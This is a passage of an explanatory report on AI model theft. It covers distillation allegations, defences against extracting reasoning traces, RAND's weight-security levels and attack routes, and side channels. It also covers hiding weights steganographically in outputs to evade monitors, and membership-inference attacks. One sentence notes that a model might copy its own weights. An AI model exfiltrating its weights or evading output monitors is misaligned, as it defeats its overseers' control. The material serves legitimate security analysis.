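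*L*(*θ*) = −(1/*N*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*t*</sub> ln *p*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*y*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> | *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, *y*<sub>*i*,1</sub>, …, *y*<sub>*i*,*t*−1</sub>)

Here *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is a prompt, *y*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is the *t*-th token of the teacher's answer, and *p*<sub>*θ*</sub> is the probability the student assigns to that token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens. If the student assigns a probability of 0.1 to the teacher's next token, that token adds 2.30 to the sum. If training raises the probability to 0.8, the token adds only 0.22.

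A company that distils its own model has an easier job than a rival that sees only text, because it can see the probabilities behind each word. If the teacher would continue a sentence with "rest" 70% of the time and "drink" 30% of the time, the company can train the student on those proportions directly. A rival's student has to learn them from many answers, because each answer contains only one of the two words. Given enough data, both methods push the student towards the same result. Hiding the probabilities therefore only slows distillation, although it makes stealing a model's last layer much harder.

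The teacher can also serve as a grader. In reinforcement learning, the student writes its own answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The objective is to maximise the average score

*J*(*θ*) = E[ *r*(*x*, *y*) ]

where *y* is an answer the student has written to prompt *x*, and *r* is the score. If the student writes three answers for one patient and the teacher scores them 2, 5 and 8, training typically compares each with the average of 5, so it encourages the last answer and discourages the first. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics in this way. A student that gets only scores never reads the teacher's prose, so a watermark hidden in the teacher's wording can't reach it.

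A student model trained on a teacher's answers resembles the teacher on the kinds of questions in its training set, but otherwise behaves more like the base model it started from. A copy of the teacher's weights, by contrast, has every ability the teacher has, including those the copier never thought to ask about. The student can have a different architecture and be much smaller, which makes it cheaper to run. It doesn't come with the filters that the owner runs alongside the teacher, and if the distiller removed refusals from the training data, the student had little chance to learn when to refuse.

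The distiller also doesn't have to break into anything. The think tank CNAS (2026) points out that American companies have invested heavily in protecting their weights, but distillation bypasses this protection because it doesn't require access to the weights.

### The 2026 allegations

OpenAI and Google complained of distillation on 12 February 2026, as Computer Weekly reported in *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. In a letter to a US House of Representatives committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of continuing to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. It wrote that Chinese companies used networks of unauthorised resellers, and that some had moved on from collecting reasoning traces to a longer process that combined generated data, large-scale cleaning and training on preferences. Google described a campaign that used more than 100,000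 prompts to try to reproduce the reasoning of its Gemini model in languages other than English, but did not say who was behind it.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with an accusation against three named companies. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Company | Exchanges | Abilities targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, and inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
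| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding and tool use |

MiniMax accounts for almost four-fifths of the total, while DeepSeek, probably the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1%. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and it said the companies got access through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

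The US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made the broadest accusation in September. In a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), they named the same three companies along with Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai. They wrote that the six had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

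Further accusations concerned hidden reasoning. Tom's Hardware, in *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, reported that OpenAI had found 16,000 attempts to extract it by more than 4,000 users on two days in July. OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to the core of the campaign but did not say how many of the users they controlled, and it described the attempts as "not necessarily successful". Tom's Hardware also reported Anthropic's separate charge that Moonshot had relayed almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude in ten days. A company can relay requests to collect real questions and Claude's answers for distillation, or simply to have Claude do the work for its customers.

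China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the advisory the day after its release. The ministry called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use everywhere, including in the United States, according to National Law Review's translation in *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). It also accused Washington of a double standard, saying that American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models. The ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States used distillation as a pretext for suppressing Chinese firms, Xinhua reported in *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026).

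DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had denied in July that distillation produced its Kimi K3 model. At the time, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had distilled his company's models.

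### How far the evidence goes

Most of this evidence comes from parties with something to gain. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. It has also long supported US export controls on advanced chips, and its February post uses the allegations to defend those controls. Anthropic argues that people mistake rapid Chinese progress for proof that the controls have failed, when that progress depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. The US agencies and the Chinese ministry speak for governments competing over the same industry.

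Anthropic is an interested party, but it may still be right. Its case is stronger on who sent the requests than on what they did with the answers. It cited IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata, which it said matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff and led to specific researchers at DeepSeek. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. But Anthropic's post describes this evidence without reproducing it, so outsiders have to take the attribution largely on trust.

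A provider's logs are weaker evidence of what the companies did with the answers. In the clearest case, MiniMax's, Anthropic found the campaign while it was still running, compared its timing with MiniMax's published product plans, and saw almost half the traffic move to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release. That looks like MiniMax was collecting training data, though it would also fit a company that wanted the best coding assistant available. According to the advisory, MiniMax also used Claude for its own software development. Using Claude to write code may have broken Anthropic's rules, but it is not distillation.

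The advisory also makes more specific claims, some of which are inconsistent. It states that DeepSeek distilled several models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But the models it lists include Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, all too late to have been used in that period. Even the oldest Claude model listed, Claude 3.7, came out a month after R1. The agencies may have meant the updated versions of R1 and V3 that DeepSeek released later, or they may have given the wrong end date.

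The list for Moonshot has a different problem. It includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published under a permissive licence. Moonshot would not have needed an account, fraudulent or otherwise, to train on its answers. Under the Frontier Model Forum's definition, this would be authorised distillation. Perhaps the agencies listed every American model they had evidence of in Moonshot's training data, without separating permitted use from forbidden use. The mistakes don't refute the main accusation, but they make it risky to rely on any single entry in the lists.

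The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. That data may have cost little. At $15 per million tokens, a common price for a leading model's output in 2025, ten billion tokens cost $150,000. The omission is large only if the cost of the data includes what the American companies spent building the models that generated it.

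### How much a student owes its teacher

The count of sixteen million exchanges is weak evidence of how much a student model improved. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, published by Interconnects, argues that the benefits are very uneven. A laboratory without its own training process for some ability can improve a great deal by quickly distilling data from the leading model. Much other distillation is mundane work, such as cleaning up data a company already has, which uses many of the teacher's tokens but could be done with any of several models.

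To measure the teacher's contribution, a researcher would train two copies of the same student, one on the teacher's answers and the other on an equal amount of data from elsewhere. The researcher would also need to test the student before training to find out what it could already do. The main comparison by Liu and colleagues left out that baseline score.

OpenAI ran a controlled experiment to test whether exact reasoning traces add anything to what an ordinary user can see. Each run began with the same student model. One version learned from the teacher's final answers, summaries of its reasoning and its use of tools, while another had the exact traces. The tasks covered coding and defensive cybersecurity, and OpenAI tested how much offensive cybersecurity ability transferred to the student.

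After fine-tuning, the student with the exact traces usually did better than the other student. According to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026), after a further round of training it stayed ahead only when it could use the most computing power tested, and fell behind with less. OpenAI still took the results to suggest that protecting traces can limit the transfer of dangerous skills. The results support a modest version of that claim, but they can't show how much distillation as a whole contributes, since both students learned from the teacher. OpenAI also has a commercial reason to want its traces protected.

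Nobody outside Moonshot can run such an experiment on Kimi K3, because it would mean training the model again without the disputed data. The agencies say Moonshot took "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and Moonshot was already answering questions about K3 in July, so Fable's answers can only have entered late in K3's development. Late training can matter a good deal for skills such as coding, but it is a less likely source of the broad knowledge a model acquires earlier from vast amounts of text.

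A student model that only imitates its teacher will tend to stay below the teacher's level. But a company can filter out the teacher's errors, combine several teachers, and continue with reinforcement learning on problems that a computer can check, and the student can then surpass its teacher. This makes US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim in September that Chinese companies "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us" too strong. Wildeford, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, worries that because AI systems now help to build their successors, a distilled model also gives its owner a better starting point for the next one.

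### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary practice

Google said the extraction of its model was effectively "a form of intellectual property (IP) theft". Anthropic complained more specifically that three Chinese companies had violated its terms of service and regional restrictions. Lichtenberg (2026) noted the next day, in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, that Anthropic had not announced any lawsuits.

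People who call distillation theft argue that the teacher model's owner paid for research, data and computing power, while a rival gets some of the benefit for the price of the queries. But the owner still has the model, the rival paid for the answers, and companies have always bought their competitors' products to learn from them. Critics therefore need to explain what made this purchase wrongful. They usually say that the buyer had agreed not to use the answers this way or had used a false identity to get them.

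That answer bases the complaint on contracts and fraud, which leaves a gap. Developers can buy logs of conversations that other people had with American models through legitimate accounts, as Tom's Hardware explained in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). The buyer may never have accepted the provider's terms. If distillation is wrong because it breaks a promise, a company that buys logs may have done nothing wrong, even though its student model learns the same things. If distillation is wrong because it takes the model's abilities, the source of the answers shouldn't matter.

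The Chinese ministry's charge of a double standard is partly sound, since the practice is evidently not limited to China. The same article cites a claim in the *South China Morning Post* that the American company Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, among other models, to generate early training data. But Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, and if its licence allows this use, the comparison fails because Thinking Machines had permission. A better example for the ministry is xAI, Elon Musk's American company. *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* (Engadget, 2026) relays OpenAI's statement that Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI was Musk's opponent in that lawsuit, so it had its own reasons to repeat the admission.

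Critics also reply that the accusers trained their own models on other people's work. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case about pirated books, roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works. Music publishers are suing Anthropic for $3 billion, and OpenAI faces a group of copyright cases in New York. Computer Weekly asked Anthropic, OpenAI and Google how the Chinese companies' conduct differed from their own and received no answer before publication.

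In 2023, Anthropic told the US Copyright Office that training on copyrighted works was fair use, in part because it "does not prevent the sale of the original works". A distilled chatbot competes directly with the chatbot it learned from, so distillation looks worse than training on novels by that standard. But many writers say that chatbots compete with them too. And if learning from text without the author's consent is lawful as long as the result is sufficiently different, it is hard to see why Claude's text should have more protection than a novelist's.

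Using fraudulent accounts to collect a model's answers is wrong even if the company that made the model has itself wronged authors. The public evidence best supports a charge of breach of contract. Calling it theft is a stronger claim, because it treats a model's abilities as property that somebody can take by asking questions. Anthropic and OpenAI also make a separate national security argument, warning that distilled models spread dangerous abilities without safeguards. If that is true, it would be just as true of a distilled model whose maker had paid for a licence.

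### Defences and their cost to honest users

Providers first try to identify the accounts collecting their models' answers. The US agencies advised them to verify identities more strictly and to look for individual subscriptions with usage typical of a large business. OpenAI acts against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks*, and it shares warning signs with other providers. A large number of bans does not necessarily mean that these measures are working, because when Anthropic bans one account in a reseller's network, a new one takes its place.

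A provider can also protect its models' reasoning traces, the material that distillers value most. Anthropic restricted the movement of traces between accounts and models, trained classifiers to block attempts to extract them, and sped up its bans. Its October 2026 post, *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks*, reports early evidence that these measures cut the amount of data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The Straits Times, in *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, quoted the company's more precise wording, that the number of extracted reasoning tokens was 10 to 100 times lower than before.

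Anthropic measured the figure itself, and it covers reasoning tokens on the company's own platform. A distiller who switched from collecting traces to collecting millions of ordinary answers would improve the figure while still training a student model. KultureGeek makes a similar point in *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* about distillers who move to another provider. Hiding traces also deprives distillers of only part of the traces' value, because they can have another model write plausible reasoning to fit the visible answers.

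OpenAI reported a comparable improvement in November. Its automated attackers, which adapt to the model's responses, recovered reasoning from an earlier request 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2% of the time against the newer GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. These results are also internal and cover only the attacks OpenAI thought to try. Earlier in the year, outside researchers had recovered hidden reasoning from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google through the companies' weaker models, but they could no longer do so after the companies responded to their report.

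Measures against distillation also burden honest customers. Anthropic puts its classifiers' false positive rate below 0.1%. If that rate applies to each request, a service that handles ten million honest requests a day could wrongly block up to 10,000 of them. KultureGeek reports that since 24 September the company has also charged for some blocked requests. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but it also means that an innocent customer can be charged for a wrongly blocked request. Some customers had to change their software to fit the new rules on traces. Anthropic says it turned away trillions of tokens' worth of paid traffic.

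Altered answers raise a harder problem because the customer may not know about them. *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the US agencies suggested providers vary their responses to suspected distillers, limit the depth of reasoning, or introduce inconsistencies of style. Providers could also send suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A change of style does little harm to a customer suspected by mistake, but a weaker model can do a lot. If the medical company mistook one of its insurers for a distiller, the insurer would receive worse advice about real patients and have no reason to doubt it.

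Anthropic has used silent measures against users building competing models. In a passage that Willison (2026) quoted in June, the company said Fable 5 would become less effective for these users without notice. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic and fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Its measures against distillation attempts, by contrast, were to be visible to the user. Visible blocks allow innocent customers to complain, but they also alert distillers, who can then try another method.

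If all of this fails, the owner can examine the finished student model for signs of copying. The watermarks and ownership tests in the benchmark by Liu and colleagues gave unreliable results, and distillation is especially hard to detect this way. Two models can share phrases and mistakes because they trained on the same public text, some of which other models wrote. Access to the student's weights, which many Chinese developers release for free download, doesn't settle the matter either, because distillation doesn't copy the original model's weights.

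Even a fairly good test would produce false accusations. If 10 of 200 models on the market had been trained on answers from the medical company's chatbot, a test that flags 80% of such models and 2% of unrelated ones would correctly flag 8 and wrongly flag about 4. About a third of the accusations would then be false. A positive result would justify a closer look at the account records, which supplied most of the evidence in the 2026 allegations.

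## Taking the weights themselves

Someone who copies a model's weight file gets the model itself, rather than a student model trained to imitate it. Apart from its size, a weight file is like any other valuable file, and most ways of stealing it are old, such as breaking into a computer, bribing an employee or passing on a copy received in confidence.

### Where the weights are readable

A company can encrypt its weights in storage and in transit between machines, but a machine normally has to decrypt them to train, test or run the model, which leaves readable weights in its memory. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) lists five settings that need protection: training, research on finished models, use by the developer's own staff, the public API, and on-premises deployment, where another organisation runs the model on its own machines.

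The medical company may have more copies of its model than it realises. Suppose the model has 70 billion parameters at two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in total. One copy is on the server where staff fine-tuned the model, another is in a backup, and several more are in the memory of the machines that answer patients. If a hospital runs the chatbot in its own building, the hospital's technicians have a copy too. Developers of leading models often give outsiders only an API to avoid that last risk, as one of them explained in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*.

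The security team may overlook some copies, such as snapshots left over from training or a duplicate that a researcher meant to be temporary. RAND illustrates the danger with a case from outside AI, the theft of a US government employee's laptop containing personal data on 17.5 million veterans and serving military personnel. The medical company's whole model could be stolen in a similar way, since it would fit on a USB stick.

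### Routes to the weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It then compiled 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine groups. For most of them the researchers found real attacks, though mainly on systems other than AI models. RAND also scored how likely a single operation would be to succeed, from 1 (a chance of up to 20%) to 5 (over 80%). One example from each group shows how much depends on the attacker:

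| Group | Example | Amateur | Criminal group or insider | Top-priority state operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Using a flaw the victim hasn't patched | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking an employee | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Undermining access control | Flaws in the access-control software | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Bypassing the security system | Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 3 | 5 |
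| AI-specific attacks | Distillation | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Access to data or networks | Side channels | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Physical access | Reaching the machine in person | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Supply chain | Services and equipment the company uses | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Human intelligence | Bribery | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The experts scored how likely each attack was to bring a thief closer to the weights, not how likely the thief was to steal the model, and they assumed a typical technology company with basic security. A thief who needs three steps in a row, each with an 80% chance of success, completes all three only about half the time. But a company may face many thieves. If ten independent operations each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%.

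RAND warned that the scores for AI-specific attacks could change quickly. If the distillation allegations of 2026 are even roughly right, the score of 2 for criminal groups and insiders already looks low. Low scores for states may also be unreliable. Several national security experts told RAND that the public never learns of most advanced state operations, so a list of known attacks will understate what states can do.

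### Five kinds of attacker, five levels of security

RAND ranks attackers by "operational capacity" (OC), which combines their skill, time, money and existing access. Each of its five security levels (SL) should stop the attackers of the same number:

| Attacker | Rough upper limit of resources | Examples of what the matching security level adds |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic encryption, access logs, multifactor login |
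| OC2, opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside security tests |
| OC3, criminal groups and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
| OC4, standard state operations | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, state support | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights in use |
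| OC5, top-priority state operations | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion, state infrastructure | Storage on a completely isolated network |

Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. SL3 also requires two independent layers of security, SL4 four and SL5 eight, because a capable attacker will probably get through some of them. The scheme covers insider threats only from SL3 up, so a company at SL2 could have good passwords, encrypted disks and round-the-clock staff and still lose its model to a disgruntled engineer. Like most security schemes, this one is designed to stop human thieves, though some developers also consider the possibility that a model might copy its own weights.

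RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably require help from national security agencies. Even an isolated network can leak. According to one of RAND's experts, tests of classified networks for accidental contact with the internet find it about 300 times a year.

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Some wanted no more than a few dozen people to have access to the weights, and others thought that limit was unnecessary or unworkable. The upper levels are therefore informed guesses about what would work, and RAND doesn't present them as a standard.

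Developers claim less than SL5. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced tighter security, including limits on outgoing data, but did not claim it could stop a state that singled it out as a target. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025), co-written by an Anthropic employee, proposes checking a model's answers for smuggled weights as a step from SL3 towards SL4. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026), a later RAND report, says only that most leading developers "might already" be using the measures for the lower levels. Outsiders can't easily check any of this, because publishing the details of a company's defences would help attackers.

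### Leaks and other stolen secrets

By RAND's count in 2024, the weights of a leading model had leaked for good at least once and perhaps twice. The first leak was of Meta's LLaMA. In February 2023 Meta began giving the weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later someone posted a download link on the forum 4chan. The second was "miqu", which an anonymous user uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, in January 2024. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an older Mistral model.

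Meta and Mistral had already given the weights to others, so neither leak required a break-in. Once a file is on other people's machines, most of the measures in RAND's security levels no longer apply to it. Meta also could not recall the copies. These cases provide little evidence of how well a developer's own servers would withstand an attack.

In 2024, US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in the company's AI data centres. The charges did not concern a model's weights, although news reports often mention the case alongside model theft. Someone with plans for a data centre still has to build it, gather the data and train a model, all of which someone with the weights can skip.

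Knowledge of the methods behind a model can still be extremely valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. This knowledge is also harder to guard than weights, because an engineer can explain a training method over dinner or a visitor can read it off a screen, but nobody can memorise 70 billion numbers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore include attacks that hardly matter for weights, such as looking over someone's shoulder and coaxing secrets out of staff. A stolen weight file can also reveal some of the methods used to produce it.

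### What side channels reveal

A side channel is a physical trace of a computation, such as the time it takes, the power it uses or the radio waves the chip gives off. For example, a longer calculation might mean the network has more layers. According to OWASP's *Runtime conventional security threats*, an attacker can use side channels to learn the model's structure, the kind of data it processes, and sometimes particular weights.

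Most successful experiments give the attacker a lot of help. In 2019, Batina and colleagues recovered the structure and weights of small neural networks, but they knew the inputs and held an electromagnetic probe close to a simple microcontroller. The DeepSniffer attack infers only a network's architecture, from how a graphics processor moves data in and out of memory. A thief outside a data centre can't put a probe on a chip, and a large model runs across many chips that serve many users at once.

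The size of the weights is a further obstacle. Through a side channel that leaked a steady 1,000 bytes a second, a one-terabyte model would take almost 32 years to extract, but the 32-byte key that decrypts it would take about a thirtieth of a second. Many of RAND's experts thought that leaking a whole large model through a side channel was infeasible, but RAND notes that an attacker could still use one to obtain a key or bypass a login.

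Software flaws can expose more than physical traces do. RAND cites LeftoverLocals, a flaw disclosed in January 2024 that let one program read data another program had left in a graphics processor's memory, possibly including model weights. The attacker had to be running a program on the same machine.

OWASP suggests adding random delays or noise to hide timing patterns, and shielding the hardware to block emissions. SL5 goes further and requires every answer to take the same amount of time. Simple questions would then take as long to answer as difficult ones. That may be acceptable in a weapons laboratory, but it would annoy patients asking about minor symptoms.

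### Encryption while the model runs

Ordinary encryption protects the weights on a stolen disk, but not from an intruder who controls the server while the model is running. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this second kind of theft. The processor decrypts the weights only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's administrator can't read. The owner can withhold the decryption key until the hardware has proved that it is running approved software.

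RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, though in mid-2024 they did not consider it ready for production use. OWASP calls it potentially "highly effective", even against side channels. The claim about side channels seems optimistic, since researchers have repeatedly used them to extract secrets from trusted execution environments. Confidential computing would also not have stopped the leaks from Meta and Mistral, because the recipients had the weights as ordinary files.

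### Limits on outgoing data

An intruder who has reached readable weights still has to get them out. If the owner caps the amount of data that can leave the servers, the shortest possible theft takes

time = size of the weight file / permitted daily outflow

If the medical company allows 20 gigabytes of outbound data a day, a thief needs at least seven days to copy out its 140-gigabyte file. That assumes the thief can use the whole allowance, which the company also needs for sending answers to patients.

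Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, consider an intruder who already controls the server but can't plug in a USB stick. The defender inspects outgoing traffic, so the intruder opens customer accounts and hides pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers, a technique called steganography. The theft then takes

*T* = *M* *c* / (*E* *N* *s*)

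days, where *M* is the size of the model, *c* is the fraction of that size left after compression, *E* is the data each account receives per day, *N* is the number of accounts, and *s* is the share of that data that can carry hidden content. If the owner has a chance *p* of noticing each day, the thief finishes undetected with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*T*</sup>.

Suppose the medical chatbot speaks its answers, so each account receives about 10 megabytes of audio a day. The intruder has 200 accounts and can hide data in a tenth of the audio, which gives 200 megabytes a day. Without compression (*c* = 1), the theft takes 700 days. If the company has a 2% chance of noticing each day, the intruder has less than one chance in a million of finishing. If the intruder can compress the file to a sixteenth of its size, the theft takes 44 days and has a 41% chance of success.

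The format of the answers matters just as much. If the chatbot sent only text, at ten pages (about 30 kilobytes) a day per account, the same 200 accounts would need more than 600 years to carry out the uncompressed file. A service that also sends voice, images or video lets a thief move more data each day.

How far a thief can compress a model is less certain. Companies already compress models to run them more cheaply, but they need the result to work immediately. A thief can accept a damaged model and repair it later with extra training. Brown and colleagues compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 1.15 bits per parameter, instead of the usual 16, and then trained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on a standard knowledge test fell by only 1.6%. A model with random weights given the same training did no better than guessing, so the ability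 came from the compressed weights.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. A compressed model with 7 billion parameters scored 48.5% on the same test, well above the 34.0% that an existing compression method achieved, but random guessing would score 25%. The most alarming figure, a 160-fold compression of a model with 70 billion parameters, comes from measuring how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. Brown and colleagues present it as a possibility, and confirming it would require testing the repaired model.

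A company can also check the model's answers. A language model chooses each token partly at random, but the randomness comes from a starting number called a seed. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can calculate which token should come next. Rinberg and colleagues propose that a separate, isolated server repeat this calculation and flag answers that don't fit. Because different machines round numbers slightly differently, more than one token can be valid at some points in an answer, and an intruder who wants to avoid detection can hide information only in the choice between those tokens.

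On a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the data an intruder could take out to less than 0.5% of the traffic. Stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends one terabyte a day would take more than 200 days instead of one, and by then the model might be out of date. But if the thief could also compress the model sixteenfold, 200 days would become less than two weeks.

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) adapts this kind of check so that the owner can run it after every answer without false alarms building up over time. It quickly caught intruders who did not know the seed, but some who knew it went unnoticed for 250 answers by sending only a few hundredths of a bit per token. At 0.04 bits per token, a service producing ten billion tokens a day would take about 55 years to leak one terabyte. Leaking a 256-bit key that protects the weights would take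 only 6,400 tokens, or a few long answers, so such small secrets are easier to steal than the weights, as they are with side channels.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about output limits. Some considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect honest customers, while others thought they would fail and also badly restrict legitimate use. Much depends on the service, because a company that sends text can set a low limit without anyone noticing, but one that streams video can't.

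If someone steals the weights anyway, a forensic watermark may help the owner trace them. The owner hides an identifying pattern in the weights and can later look for it in a suspicious model. Brown and colleagues found that this required few resources and was reasonably robust, and they thought it the most promising of the three defences they tested. The watermark helps only if the owner can examine the suspect's weights, and a thief who uses the model in private has no reason to share them.

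### Stealing the file or copying the answers

Direct theft and query-based copying leave the thief with different things:

| | Direct weight theft | Query-based copying |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The whole model, or nearly all of it after compression | An imitation, except for small or simple models |
| Cost | Almost nothing for a trusted recipient, up to a state operation's budget for an outsider | The price of the queries and any training |
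| Detectability | Access logs and unusual outgoing traffic | Every question is in the owner's logs, but may look normal |
| Owner's safeguards | Filters and monitoring are gone, and the thief can train out refusals | Filters are gone, and the student refuses only if it learned to |

Weights are attractive to thieves mainly because they are complete. Brown and colleagues note that models distilled through queries usually perform much worse than the originals. RAND cites a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4 and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. A thief with the weights would pay only the running cost. The thief would also need the architecture, but RAND thinks it might be inferred from the structure of the weights.

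How the methods compare in difficulty depends on what access the thief already has. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, observe that ordinary cyberattacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on its model if the attacker already has access. This is consistent with RAND's scores, which give even a top-priority state operation only a 3 for extracting a model through queries, but a 5 for bribery.

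It is harder to say which kind of theft an owner is more likely to notice. A distillation campaign must keep querying the owner's servers, and Anthropic caught one while it was still running. A weight thief may need access only once, and an engineer who opens a file as part of the job leaves an ordinary log entry. RAND reports that most advanced intrusions go undiscovered for years. A competitor with no contacts inside the medical company would probably still begin with the chatbot, because an account costs little and a failed attempt carries little risk, but an engineer who already has the password doesn't need the chatbot.

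## Where model theft and the disclosure of sensitive data overlap

The medical company fine-tuned its model on consultation notes, so the contractor who copied the weight file may be able to recover some of what patients told their doctors. If so, the patients have lost control of their medical histories, probably without knowing that the model exists, in addition to the company's loss of a trade secret.

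Both losses are breaches of confidentiality, which is why NIST's taxonomy puts both under privacy. They can also happen through the same interface. OWASP's *Input threats* lists sensitive data extraction and model copying among the attacks that work by sending inputs to a running system. Many of its recommended controls apply to both: monitoring, rate limits, access control and less detailed confidence scores. In the fever tool, a thief could use a returned probability of 0.3100 to write one of the three equations needed to solve for the weights. Somebody else might infer from an unusually confident probability that a particular patient was in the training data. The company's logs would contain the same sort of request in both cases.

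A company can recover from model theft more easily than a person can recover from the disclosure of sensitive data. The company can train a better model and leave the thief with an outdated one, but a patient whose diagnosis leaks can't make it private again. The company also has a commercial reason to prevent theft, whereas a leaked record mostly harms the person it describes.

### Ways of getting data out of a model

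Membership inference reveals only whether a record was in the training data. Researchers often measure an attack's success by its advantage:

advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate

The true-positive rate is the share of training records that the attacker correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that the attacker wrongly flags. Suppose the attacker has details of 1,000 patients whose notes were in the training data and 1,000 similar patients whose notes were not. If the attack flags 600 of the first group and 400 of the second, its advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Random guessing has an advantage of 0, and a perfect attack has an advantage of 1.

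A leak can be serious even when the attack's advantage is low. An attack that flags 50 patients from the first group and one from the second has an advantage of only 0.049, but 50 of the 51 people it flags were in the data. Conversely, an attack with a higher advantage may be nearly useless if few of the candidates were in the data. In a town of 10,000 people, of whom 100 were in the training set, the attack with an advantage of 0.2 would flag 60 people correctly and 3,960 wrongly.

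Reconstruction attacks recover the contents of a record. They were first used against published statistics, where simple arithmetic is sometimes enough. If ten patients had an average temperature of 38.2 °C and nine of them averaged 38.0 °C, the tenth had a temperature of 40.0 °C. Model inversion is a less exact version for trained models. It produces a typical example of a class, such as an image resembling the photographs of one person in a face-recognition system, but Vassilev and colleagues note that it can't directly reconstruct the training data. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a record and uses the model to work out a missing sensitive detail.

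In property inference, an attacker tries to learn something about the dataset as a whole, such as what fraction of the medical company's notes came from patients with HIV. That fraction need not identify any patient, but it could reveal which clinics supplied the notes, and both the clinics and the company may want to keep that secret.

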